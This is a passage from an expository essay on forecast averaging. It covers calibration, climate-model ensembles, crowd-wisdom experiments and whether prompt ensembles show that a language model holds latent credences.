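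Mattei and Garreau found the same split in human guesses. About 450 people had predicted the audience scores of 20 films, out of 100, months before release. For each film, Mattei and Garreau drew random crowds of up to 50 guesses and measured the error of the crowd's mean. The squared error fell as the crowds grew. They also tried two losses that level off for large errors and so are not convex there. Both fell with crowd size for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the mean of all guesses was within 10 points of the actual score, but rose for *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where the mean was further off.

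A prompt ensemble is more accurate than its average prompt only if the model's probability, averaged over the wordings, falls on the correct side of one half often enough to make up for the questions where averaging gives the wrong answer. Jensen's inequality does not guarantee this.

### Calibration

The average of two calibrated forecasters can score better than either of them and still be badly calibrated. Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that two tossed fair coins both landed heads. Ann sees only the first coin and Ben only the second. Each gives a probability of 0.5 after seeing heads and 0 after seeing tails.

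| Coins | Chance | Ann's and Ben's forecasts | Average | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | happens |
| One head, one tail | 1/2 | 0.5 and 0, in either order | 0.25 | does not happen |
| Both tails | 1/4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | does not happen |

Averaging can improve the Brier score while making calibration worse. Suppose Ann and Ben each say 0.5 on half of the occasions and 0 on the rest, and the event happens exactly when both say 0.5, which is a quarter of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because for each of them the event happens half of the time when they say 0.5 and never when they say 0. Each has a Brier loss of ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, and their average has a lower loss of ¼ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.0625 ≈ 0.094. But the event always happens when the average is 0.5 and never happens when it is 0.25, so the expected calibration error rises from 0 to ¼ × 0.5 + ½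 × 0.25 = 0.25.

The coins illustrate a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. For the ordinary mean, a short proof uses the ambiguity decomposition. When a calibrated forecaster says p, the event happens on a fraction p of those occasions, so her average Brier loss on them is p(1 − p). Her average loss over all occasions is therefore the base rate minus the average of p².

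Now suppose that the mean forecast were calibrated too. Its average square is smaller than the members' by V, the average variance between them, so by this formula it would score V worse than the average member, whereas by the ambiguity decomposition it scores V better. Both can be true only if V is zero, which means the forecasters never disagree. So whenever calibrated forecasters disagree, their mean has a better Brier score than their average score but is not calibrated.

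The mean of calibrated forecasts is too cautious, because it stays too close to the base rate. Ann's and Ben's average still contains everything they know. Replacing 0.5 with 1 and 0.25 with 0 would turn it into a perfect forecast, the one that someone who saw both coins would give. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend a correction of this kind, using a flexible curve to convert the average into a recalibrated probability. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) restates the problem for weather forecasts and notes that plain averaging remains widespread in econometrics.

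The same caution helps when the members are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging tends to widen forecasts of quantities such as temperature, and they use this to explain why it succeeded with forecasts that were too narrow. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is moving extreme probabilities towards the middle.

This improvement requires no knowledge. Suppose a random number generator answers questions about fair coin tosses with 0.9 or 0.1, each half of the time. Its expected calibration error is 0.4 and its Brier loss is 0.41. The average of two such generators is 0.5 on half of the questions, where it is perfectly calibrated, and 0.9 or 0.1 on the rest. Its calibration error is 0.2 and its Brier loss is 0.33. With many generators, the average approaches 0.5 on every question, and the calibration error approaches zero.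 One would therefore expect better calibration from a prompt ensemble of overconfident answers that disagree, whatever their source.

The effect of averaging on calibration depends on how much the generators disagree. If the two generators always produced the same number, averaging would leave the calibration error at 0.4. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, likewise reports that the average of human experts' forecasts may stay overconfident if the experts are overconfident in similar ways, but may become underconfident with more diversity.

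Averaging several neural networks usually improves calibration, and so does data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* reports that using both made the networks more accurate but could make their calibration worse. This could happen if each technique makes the predictions more cautious and the two together make them too cautious.

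### The best member

On a single yes-or-no question, the average cannot beat the best member, because it lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, and one of those is at least as close to the outcome. Over several questions, the average can beat every member, because different members can be closest on different questions. Suppose two events both happen, and one prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 while another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each prompt has a mean Brier loss of (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, while the average forecast is 0.6 for both events and has a loss of 0.16.

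By the ambiguity decomposition, the ensemble has a better Brier score than its best member exactly when the variance is larger than the gap between the average member's loss and the best member's loss. In the example, the variance is 0.09 and both prompts have the same loss, so the gap is zero. If one prompt had produced 0.9 both times and the other 0.5, the variance would have been 0.04 and the gap 0.12. The average of 0.7 would have had a loss of 0.09, against 0.01 for the better prompt.

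Winter and Nychka (2009), who compared regional climate models, conclude that the average is more skilful than the best model only if the models produce very different forecasts. This is too strong for models of equal quality. If one prompt gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 to two events that both happen, and another prompt gives 0.6 and 0.7, each prompt has a loss of 0.125, while their average has a loss of 0.1225. Large differences are necessary only if one model is clearly better than the rest.

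With two members, we can also work out how much worse the second may be. Let a² be the better member's mean squared error and b² the other's. Let ρ measure how far their errors overlap: it is the average product of their errors, divided by ab. The loss of the average is

(a² + b² + 2ρab)/4,

which is less than a² if b² + 2ρab < 3a². With no overlap, the second member's loss may be up to three times the first's, and averaging the two will still beat the better one. With an overlap of 0.9, it may be only 11% larger. For yes-or-no questions the overlap is never negative, because every forecast is too low (or exactly right) if the event happens and too high (or exactly right) if it does not.

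### Why averages of climate models beat nearly all the models

The fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared dozens of climate models with observations. The mean of the models had a smaller error than more than half of them on every variable, and often than all of them. Rougier (2016), in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, asks how much of this result follows from mathematics alone.

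Jensen's inequality explains why the mean map's error is no larger than the models' average error. The report used the root mean squared error over all points on the map. The inequality is certain to hold for this measure, though Rougier treats it as only likely. The root mean squared error is proportional to the straight-line distance between a model's map and the observed one, and by the triangle inequality, the mean map is no farther from the observed map than the models are on average.

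To explain why the mean often beats all the models, Rougier splits each model's error at each point into two parts. One is a constant bias μᵢ, such as being half a degree too warm everywhere. The other is an independent local error with variance σ². Over many points, the mean squared error of model i approaches

μᵢ² + σ²,

while that of the mean of k models approaches

μ̄² + σ²/k,

where μ̄ is the average bias. Averaging divides the local part by k, even if all the biases point the same way.

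If ten models with σ = 1 are all 0.5 too warm, each has a mean squared error of 1.25, but their mean has an error of only 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. This matters for climate models because they share code and assumptions, and Rougier considers it implausible that their biases cancel. The explanation doesn't require them to cancel, because if every bias is smaller in size than σ, the mean beats every model once there are enough models and points.

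With larger biases, the average can do worse than the best single model. If nine of the ten models were 2 degrees too warm and the tenth had no bias, the mean's squared error would be 1.8² + 0.1 = 3.34. That is better than the nine biased models' 5 but much worse than the tenth model's 1.

Rougier checked the result by simulating 42 models with only 22 map regions each, for 30 different sets of biases. When all the biases were smaller than σ, the mean beat every model with probability at least 0.94 in each set. When he raised all the biases by σ, the mean usually lost to some models but still did far better than the median model. He concludes that the climate result is more than a mathematical artefact, because it suggests that the models' overall biases are small compared with their local errors. This is probably because developers tune the overall bias more carefully than the local errors.

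Christiansen (2018), in *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality*, explains the result instead by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where each point on the map counts as one dimension. He also explains why the mean's error is often 30% smaller than the median model's. This figure follows if the observations behave like one more model drawn from the same source. Two independent draws with variance σ² have a root-mean-square difference of √2 σ, while a draw differs from the mean of many others by only about σ, which is 29% less. With thousands of points on the map, chance variation in these distances is small, so nearly every model is further from the observations than the mean is.

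Rougier replied in *Comment on "Ensemble Averaging and the Curse of Dimensionality"* (2018) by restating his condition about biases and local errors, and Christiansen continued to defend the geometric account in *Blessing of dimensionality in climate* (2021). The two accounts are closer than the exchange suggests, since both need many points and errors that are largely separate from model to model.

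Both conditions can also hold for forecasters that have no information about the events. If ten of the random number generators that answer 0.9 or 0.1 forecast several hundred events independently, each will have a Brier loss near 0.41, and none will be far ahead of the others. Their average will have a loss near 0.25 + 0.16/10 = 0.266 and will almost certainly beat all ten, although a constant forecast of 0.5 would do better still, at 0.25. Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that a prompt ensemble will beat its best prompt, but even an ensemble of random number generators can beat its best member.

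## The view that a guaranteed gain is no evidence of a credence

Sceptics about credences in language models accept that a prompt ensemble scores better than the average wording. They argue that it would do so whatever the model believed, even if it believed nothing, so the improvement is no evidence either way about whether the model has a credence.

### An identity about numbers of any kind

A critic of the diversity prediction theorem pointed out in 2007 that it holds even for measurements of fireflies' brightness, if they are read as estimates. Suppose three fireflies measure 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and we treat these readings as forecasts of rain. If it rains, their Brier losses average 0.447, while their mean of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36. If it stays dry, the figures are 0.247 and 0.16. Averaging lowers the loss by 0.087 either way, though the fireflies were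 not forecasting anything.

The critic was objecting to an argument for intellectual modesty. The average of a group's opinions has a smaller squared error than the typical opinion, and some people concluded that anyone who disagrees with the group should move towards its average. A sound argument for doing so would need premises about how the members reached their opinions. Aumann's agreement theorem, for example, assumes that two people start from the same probabilities and revise them correctly, and concludes that they cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The theorem about averages assumes nothing about how anyone reasons, so it does not by itself support any conclusion about reasoning or about what a language model believes.

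Under a different measure of error, averaging can make the expected score worse. Suppose every student in a class overestimates the answer to a problem, and the teacher deducts the square root of each student's error. Students who are off by 1 and 9 lose 1 and 3 marks, an average of 2. If both hand in the mean of their answers, they are off by 5 and lose 2.24 marks each. They would probably still benefit from discussing the problem, but only because they could share information and find mistakes.

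The example requires all the errors to lie on the same side, as they always do for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. Averaging the earlier answers of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 makes the penalty worse whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the square roots of the answers' distances from 1 average 0.602, while the mean forecast of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.632. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.760 and 0.775.

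The square-root penalty shouldn't be used to grade forecasters, because it isn't proper and, like the absolute difference, rewards exaggeration. But changing the penalty doesn't change the model's four answers or its beliefs, if it has any. If a gain under the Brier score were evidence of a credence, a loss under the square-root penalty ought to be evidence that there is none, and the same four answers would support both conclusions.

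### The likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the hypothesis after the observation equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a latent credence. She runs an experiment that would succeed 80% of the time if the model has one and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A success has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it moves her odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and raises her probability from 50% to 80%. A failure would have lowered it from 50% to 20%.

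Now suppose she averages the model's answers to several wordings and checks whether the average has a lower Brier loss than the individual answers do on average. If any of the answers differ, it will, whether or not the model has a latent credence. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her probability that the model has a latent credence stays at 50%.

A paper that reports the improvement on ten sets of questions gives no more support for a credence than a paper that reports it on one. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them leave the odds unchanged. If the ratio were even 1.1, ten independent results would multiply the odds by 2.6.

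Research on human crowds has often relied on the same comparison. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that earlier definitions of the wisdom of crowds mostly compared the crowd with its average member, and Nobre and Fontanari remark that some researchers seem to define crowd wisdom as beating the average member. By that definition, any group whose members disagree is wise.

Other comparisons do not guarantee a gain. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that the crowd's estimate was better than most members' estimates in less than 70% of its experiments. A researcher can learn something about the crowd from such a success, because a different crowd might have failed.

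### Gordon's weights and Stroop's reply

Psychologists had a similar dispute about groups of people in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1924 Kate Gordon published an experiment in which 200 people ranked ten objects by weight. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that the individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), while their average had a correlation of 0.94. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) adds that the averaged order was at least as accurate as the best individual's.

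J. R. Stroop objected in 1932 that Gordon had misinterpreted her results, which followed from the mathematics of averaging ratings and then correlating them. The reason is close to Jensen's inequality. Every ranking of ten objects has the same spread, because it uses each number from 1 to 10 once. When people disagree, their high and low ranks partly cancel, so the averaged ranks lie closer together. A correlation is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their spreads. Averaging the ranks leaves their average covariance with the true order unchanged but reduces their spread, so if the average correlation was positive, it must rise. Shrinking the spread to 44% of the original raises a correlation of 0.41 to 0.93.

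The size of the rise depends on how far people's mistakes overlap. If each ranking has a correlation r with the true order and the errors are otherwise independent, the average of K rankings has a correlation of about

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/K).

If each ranking has a correlation of 0.41 with the true order and the errors are independent, the average of ten rankings has a correlation of 0.82, and the average of fifty has 0.95. Gordon's result therefore requires only that each person can tell light from heavy a little and that people make different mistakes, without any special wisdom in groups. Kelley explained the increase in 1925 using the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when questions are added.

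Gordon answered Stroop in 1935. Preston supported Stroop in 1938 with a demonstration using sorted cards, and Eysenck followed in 1939 with an argument from the theory of psychological tests. Clemen writes that Gordon's finding turned out to be "a statistical rather than psychological artifact". The averaged rankings were far more accurate than the typical one, and Gordon's critics rejected only the psychological explanation. Sceptics about prompt ensembles likewise accept that the score improves, but not that a belief held by the model explains the improvement.

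### Gains from random numbers

A random number generator has no credences, so it shows how much improvement averaging can produce without any. Suppose it answers every question with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that every value is equally likely. Such numbers have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The expected Brier loss is the squared distance from the mean to the outcome, which is 1/4 whether or not the event happens, plus the variance:

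1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

Averaging K independent numbers leaves the mean at 1/2 and divides the variance by K, so the expected loss falls to 1/4 + 1/(12K). Weng and colleagues tried 15 wordings, and averaging that many independent numbers gives an expected loss of about 0.256.

| Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One random number | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Mean of 2 | 0.292 | 0.807 |
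| Mean of 15 | 0.256 | 0.705 |
| Constant forecast of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Averaging 15 random numbers cuts the Brier loss by 23% and the log loss by 30%. A researcher who saw the same gains in a prompt ensemble might well think that the separate answers contained valuable hidden information.

As with the generators that answered 0.9 or 0.1, the average beats the best of the 15 if there are enough questions. The best generator's Brier loss will typically be about 0.28 over 100 questions, 0.317 over 1,000 and 0.328 over 10,000, because luck matters less as the number of questions grows. The loss of the average will still be near 0.256. So beating the best prompt doesn't prove that there is a credence either.

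However, the expected loss of the random numbers is always 0.25 + 1/(12K), which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5. An ensemble that reliably beats the best constant forecast must contain information about individual events. This is a serious difference between random numbers and a capable language model, and a defender of credences might think it answers the sceptic.

The difference shows that the model's answers contain information, but information does not require belief either. Suppose three old barometers have dials that show a chance of rain, and each responds to air pressure but has its own mechanical faults. Their average would probably score better than both a typical barometer and a constant forecast, because it would reflect the pressure with less interference from the faults. Nobody would conclude that the barometers have beliefs about the weather. Showing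 that a model does have beliefs would require evidence about how it produces its answers, which the gain from averaging does not provide.

### Stable answers leave nothing to gain

The Brier gain from averaging equals the variance of the answers, so a researcher can calculate it before she learns any outcomes. If the disagreement between the answers was not already evidence of a credence, the improvement in the score cannot make it evidence.

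The log score is a partial exception, because its gain depends on the outcome, which is a fact about the world. But she can calculate both possible gains in advance, and both are positive.

The Brier gain from averaging measures disagreement among a model's answers, so it is largest for the models whose answers look least like a settled belief. Suppose three models each answer four wordings of a question about an event that then happens.

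| Answers | Mean | Average member's Brier loss | Ensemble's Brier loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.185 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The first model gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question, as a person with a firm credence of 0.7 would, so it gains nothing from averaging. The third model's answers range from 0.3 to 1, and it gains the most, although all three ensembles end up with the same forecast. A researcher who used the gain to measure credence would rank the models in the wrong order.

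A researcher could even create a gain on purpose. Suppose she adds 0.2 to the first model's answer when a coin lands heads and subtracts 0.2 when it lands tails, so that its answers are 0.9 and 0.5 about equally often. Averaging many of them gives a forecast of about 0.7, with a Brier loss about 0.04 lower than the average loss of the altered answers. This removes only the noise she added, so the forecast is no better than the original.

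People show a similar pattern when they average their own guesses. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed participants between 50 and 100 asterisks in each of 60 trials and asked how many they had seen. In the first experiment, averaging several responses from one person was more accurate than using a single response, and averaging across different people was more accurate still.

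In the second experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback, which made them much more accurate. Averaging a person's own responses then brought no benefit, because the trained participants gave almost the same answer every time. Averaging across people still helped. Fiechter and Kornell conclude that experts should ask other people for estimates instead of asking themselves again.

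The task was to estimate a number rather than a probability, but the same arithmetic applies. The gain from averaging one person's answers disappeared when training made the person more consistent and better informed. If a language model became as consistent, its prompt ensemble would lose its advantage over a single prompt just when it would be most natural to say that the model had a definite credence.

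### Averaging models that share no credence

Two separately trained models may each have a latent credence about an election, but no single credence underlies both models' answers. If averaging improved forecasts only by recovering a credence, we would have little reason to expect averaging across models to help.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that it does. The study used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, such as whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans for a stock-market listing before July 2025. Four of the five models were general-purpose: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The fifth was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on other forecasting questions.

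Each of the five models gave three forecasts per question, based on evidence that an automated search had gathered from sources published before the answer was known. The score was a rescaled log score on which a constant forecast of 0.5 earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

Aitchison and colleagues then tested every combination of five forecasts with at most three from the same model, 101 in all, to find which was best to average. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

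Each model's contribution was measured by removing it and finding the best team that could be formed without it. Removing Grok 4 worsened the score by about 1.7 points, removing the specially trained model by about 0.6, and removing GPT-5 alone or Gemini 3 Pro alone by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general-purpose models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar forecasts, so each could largely replace the other.

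These differences are small. A loss of 1.7 points corresponds to an increase of about 0.012 in the ordinary log loss per question. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and consider the ranking of the contributions more reliable than their exact size. Even the ranking could change on other questions, because they chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. The limit of three forecasts per model also ruled out a team drawn entirely from one model.

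A second comparison avoids that last problem. It averaged each model's three forecasts, then mixed three models in varying proportions, including 100% of any one of them. A mixture of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored at most 0.6 points more than the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model raised the score by about 2.7 points, though some of this may reflect that model's own skill. The best mixture was 56% the specially trained model, 26% Gemini 3 Pro and 18% GPT-5.

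The sceptic needs only the findings that forecasts from separately trained models improve when averaged, and that the most useful addition was a model that disagreed with the rest. Each model might still have its own credences, and averaging might both recover those and combine what different models know. But averaging improves forecasts even across models that share no credence, so a similar improvement within one model does not show that its answers share one.

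### Deep ensembles and larger networks

Neural network researchers had a similar debate about deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. These ensembles predict better than single networks, and many researchers thought the disagreement among their members also provided something a single network could not, such as a more trustworthy measure of uncertainty. Some interpreted the members as approximate samples from a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs about which network is correct.

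Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by comparing an ensemble with one larger network. The ensemble consisted of four small image-recognition networks, and the larger network had a similar design with wider layers. Both had a Brier loss of 0.084 on a standard set of test photographs and 0.210 on a harder set that other researchers had collected later. (These figures sum the squared errors over ten categories of image, so they are not comparable with the yes-or-no scores above.)

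The two methods also helped with the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the standard photographs and 0.76 on the harder ones. Some correlation is unsurprising, because any better predictor has the most room to improve on images that the small network gets wrong. But the correlations were about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality, even though the larger network did not average separate predictions.

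Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's networks specifically indicates that an image is unfamiliar. The networks did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each network was also less certain by itself. Among images for which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance between networks was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. They therefore advise against treating the networks as true samples from a Bayesian's beliefs, although they still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve predictions.

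Their experiments used separately trained networks, and prompt ensembles might behave differently. The precedent is still relevant because researchers attributed a special meaning to a gain that a single, better predictor could reproduce.

### Where the sceptical argument stops

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so someone who was 80% sure that a model had a latent credence should still be 80% sure after seeing the guaranteed gain, and someone who was 10% sure should stay at 10%. Fiechter and Kornell's untrained participants gained from averaging their own answers, and presumably they had some idea of how many asterisks they had seen. Averaging also improves the score of random numbers, but that is no reason to deny that the participants had some idea. The argument removes one piece of evidence for credences in language models but provides no evidence against them.

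This view also applies only to the fact that the averaged answer scores better than the individual answers do on average. The size of the disagreement can still be informative, because some explanations of the answers predict more of it than others. Fifteen uniform random numbers have an expected variance of 0.078. If a model's answers to 15 wordings have a variance of 0.002, it is clearly not answering at random. A latent credence with a little noise would explain the result much better, so the small size of the gain is evidence for a credence.

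Small disagreement is not enough by itself, since a program that always prints 0.5 has a variance of zero. The mean also limits the variance, which cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄) for answers between 0 and 1 with a mean of p̄. This limit is 0.24 when the mean is 0.6 but only about 0.02 when it is 0.98, so a variance of 0.01 is small in the first case and about half the maximum in the second. A model that is nearly certain on every question will look stable across wordings partly because its answers cannot vary much.

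## The view that averaging recovers a credence hidden by noise

People who think language models have credences can accept that the guaranteed gain from averaging is not evidence for their view. They have other reasons for holding it, and they use averaging to estimate a model's credence, as a nurse might average three blood pressure readings.

Their main reason is that rewording a question changes neither the proposition nor the network that answers. If the model has a settled view of the proposition, that view should influence its answer under every wording. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) gives the usual intuition that an answer the model is sure of should stay stable when someone rephrases the question, while one that depends on superficial cues should fluctuate.

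### A credence plus two kinds of error

The defenders' model of an answer has three parts:

pᵢ = c + aᵢ + eᵢ.

Here c is the credence, aᵢ is the effect of wording i, and eᵢ is random error, which arises because models usually generate text partly at random. If the credence is 0.7, the wording adds 0.1 and the random error is −0.05, the answer is 0.75. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind for systems in which language models label or grade text. Averaging repeated answers to one prompt reduces only the random error, while averaging across different wordings also reduces the effect of wording.

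Both errors can be large. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the probabilities models gave when a prompt was repeated had an average standard deviation of 0.097. Telling the models they would be scored by squared error moved the probabilities by 0.123 on average (as a root mean square). Random error alone would make two answers differ by about 0.136, so the new framing had a clear effect only on Llama, whose probabilities moved by 0.218.

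To see what averaging does, combine the two errors of each answer into one. Let this total error have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. The variance of an average of n answers is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is

(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

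| Number of prompts | Variance if s = 0.2 and r = 0 | Variance if s = 0.2 and r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 15 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.020 |

If the errors are unrelated, averaging over enough prompts will bring the result arbitrarily close to the credence. But errors can be related. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests will err in the same direction whenever the wording begins "Is it true that". If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below 0.02, so the average will typically miss the credence by about 0.14 however many prompts are used.

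The model also explains why averaging improves the score. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a single answer's expected Brier loss is the credence's loss plus s², which is 0.04 here. With r = 0.5, the expected loss for an average of 15 answers is the credence's loss plus 0.021. The difference of 0.019 is the expected variance among the 15 answers, as the ambiguity decomposition implies.

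A researcher cannot work out r from the answers alone, because their spread comes only from the errors that differ between prompts. The variance of those errors is (1 − r)s², or 0.02 in the example. She would see the same spread if r were 0 and s were 0.141, and would then expect the average of 15 answers to lie within about 0.04 of the credence. She also cannot separate the shared error from the credence, because a credence of 0.7 with no shared error leads to the same answers as a credence of 0.6 with a shared error of 0.1.

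The assumption that errors average to zero also fails for credences near 0 or 1. If the credence is 0.98, an answer can be at most 0.02 too high but may be much too low, so the mean will usually be below 0.98. Defenders can instead assume that the errors average to zero in log odds. The answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 then give an estimate of 0.634 rather than 0.6, so the estimate depends partly on an assumption about the noise.

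### Two guesses from one person

Psychologists have made a similar argument about people. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked participants eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second, different guess at each answer, from some participants immediately and from others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the experiment with students in Leuven, using methods registered publicly in advance. The table shows the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

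| Experiment | Second guess | Participants | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the averaged guess has a smaller error than the mean error of the two guesses, which is 597 in the first row. In all four groups, the averaged guess also had a smaller error than the first guess, which was the better of the two.

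This extra success means that the second guesses must have offset some of the mistakes in the first. If people had instead put everything they knew into the first guess and added a random amount to get the second, the random amounts in Vul and Pashler's immediate group would have needed a mean square of 638 − 555 = 83. Averaging would halve each amount and so divide its square by four, giving the average an error of 555 + 21 = 576, but its actual error was 508.

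Vul and Pashler inferred that people hold an internal probability distribution over possible answers and draw each guess from it. On this account, a delay between two guesses should make them more independent and averaging them more useful. The evidence for this is mixed. In the original experiment, the gain over the first guess was 47 for immediate guesses and 95 after three weeks, but in the replication it was 48 and 50. However, the replication found a significantly larger gain over the second guess after the delay, which the original experiment did not.

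We can also calculate from the table the overlap between the two errors, which is their average product divided by the product of their root-mean-square sizes. The overlap was 0.71 for immediate guesses and 0.55 for delayed ones in the original experiment, and 0.80 and 0.69 in the replication. The delay seems to have made the errors less alike in both experiments, although different people took part in the two conditions.

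An internal distribution of this kind need not contain a fixed credence. Someone might think of crowded American airports one time and of all the countries in Africa and Asia the next, and make a new estimate each time. The average would then combine separate pieces of evidence, as it did for Ann and Ben with their two coins.

*The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes these cases for probability judgments. It predicted that averaging independent estimates would separate true statements from false ones very well, and that averaging estimates which differ only by independent errors might give good calibration. Both predictions held up reasonably well in two studies as conditions moved away from the ideal. The defenders assume the second case for a language model, where all its answers reflect one judgment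 and differ only by noise.

### Averaging over paraphrases

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, apply a similar idea to language models. They attribute poor uncertainty estimates to prompt sensitivity, and argue that some models have learned to respond to particular wordings instead of their meaning. To correct this, they rephrase a question several times and pool the answers, so that the result reflects the model's uncertainty about the question itself.

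They tested this on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. For each question they collected 12 answers, either all to one wording of the question or spread over several paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation.

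| Model | Questions | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | TriviaQA | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Natural Questions | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 2 Base | TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 Base | Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% |

Jensen's inequality does not guarantee these gains, because AUROC depends only on how the measure ranks the answers, and the number of answers was the same in both columns. That makes them better evidence for the defenders than a lower Brier loss would be. (Cox and colleagues call AUROC a measure of calibration, but it does not compare probabilities with frequencies.)

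This can still be explained without a credence. When a model does not know an answer, a small change of wording may change its guess. Twelve answers to one wording could repeat the same wrong guess, while answers to six paraphrases would disagree. Disagreement would then be a useful sign of ignorance, whether or not the model had a degree of belief.

Defenders of this view can make a more specific argument from the two versions of Llama 2. Chat is Base with further training on human preferences, and Cox and colleagues conclude that this training made it more sensitive to wording. The defenders could say that Base had a stable estimate of its uncertainty, which the later training hid under noise. If so, using six paraphrases recovered only about half of what was lost. On TriviaQA, it raised Chat from 79.2% to 83.6%, compared with 87.5% for Base with one wording. The comparison is rough because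 the two versions did not get the same questions right.

### Errors that all the answers share

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, ran a larger experiment to measure how much error remains after averaging. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured the errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

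The errors of two answers from the same model had a median correlation of 0.906 across the problems. At that correlation, the variance formula predicts that an average of 30 answers will keep 91% of the variance of a single answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored the teams by absolute error, with a cap on very large errors, and found that averaging 30 answers reduced this error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each problem, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. However, all members of a team received the same prompt, and answers to differently worded prompts might share less error.

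These are errors relative to the truth, whereas the defenders' model concerns errors relative to the credence. If a language model firmly believes that a lake holds ten times as much water as it does, all its answers will be about ten times too high, and averaging them will recover that false belief. A defender can therefore interpret the high correlation as a sign of stable but often false beliefs.

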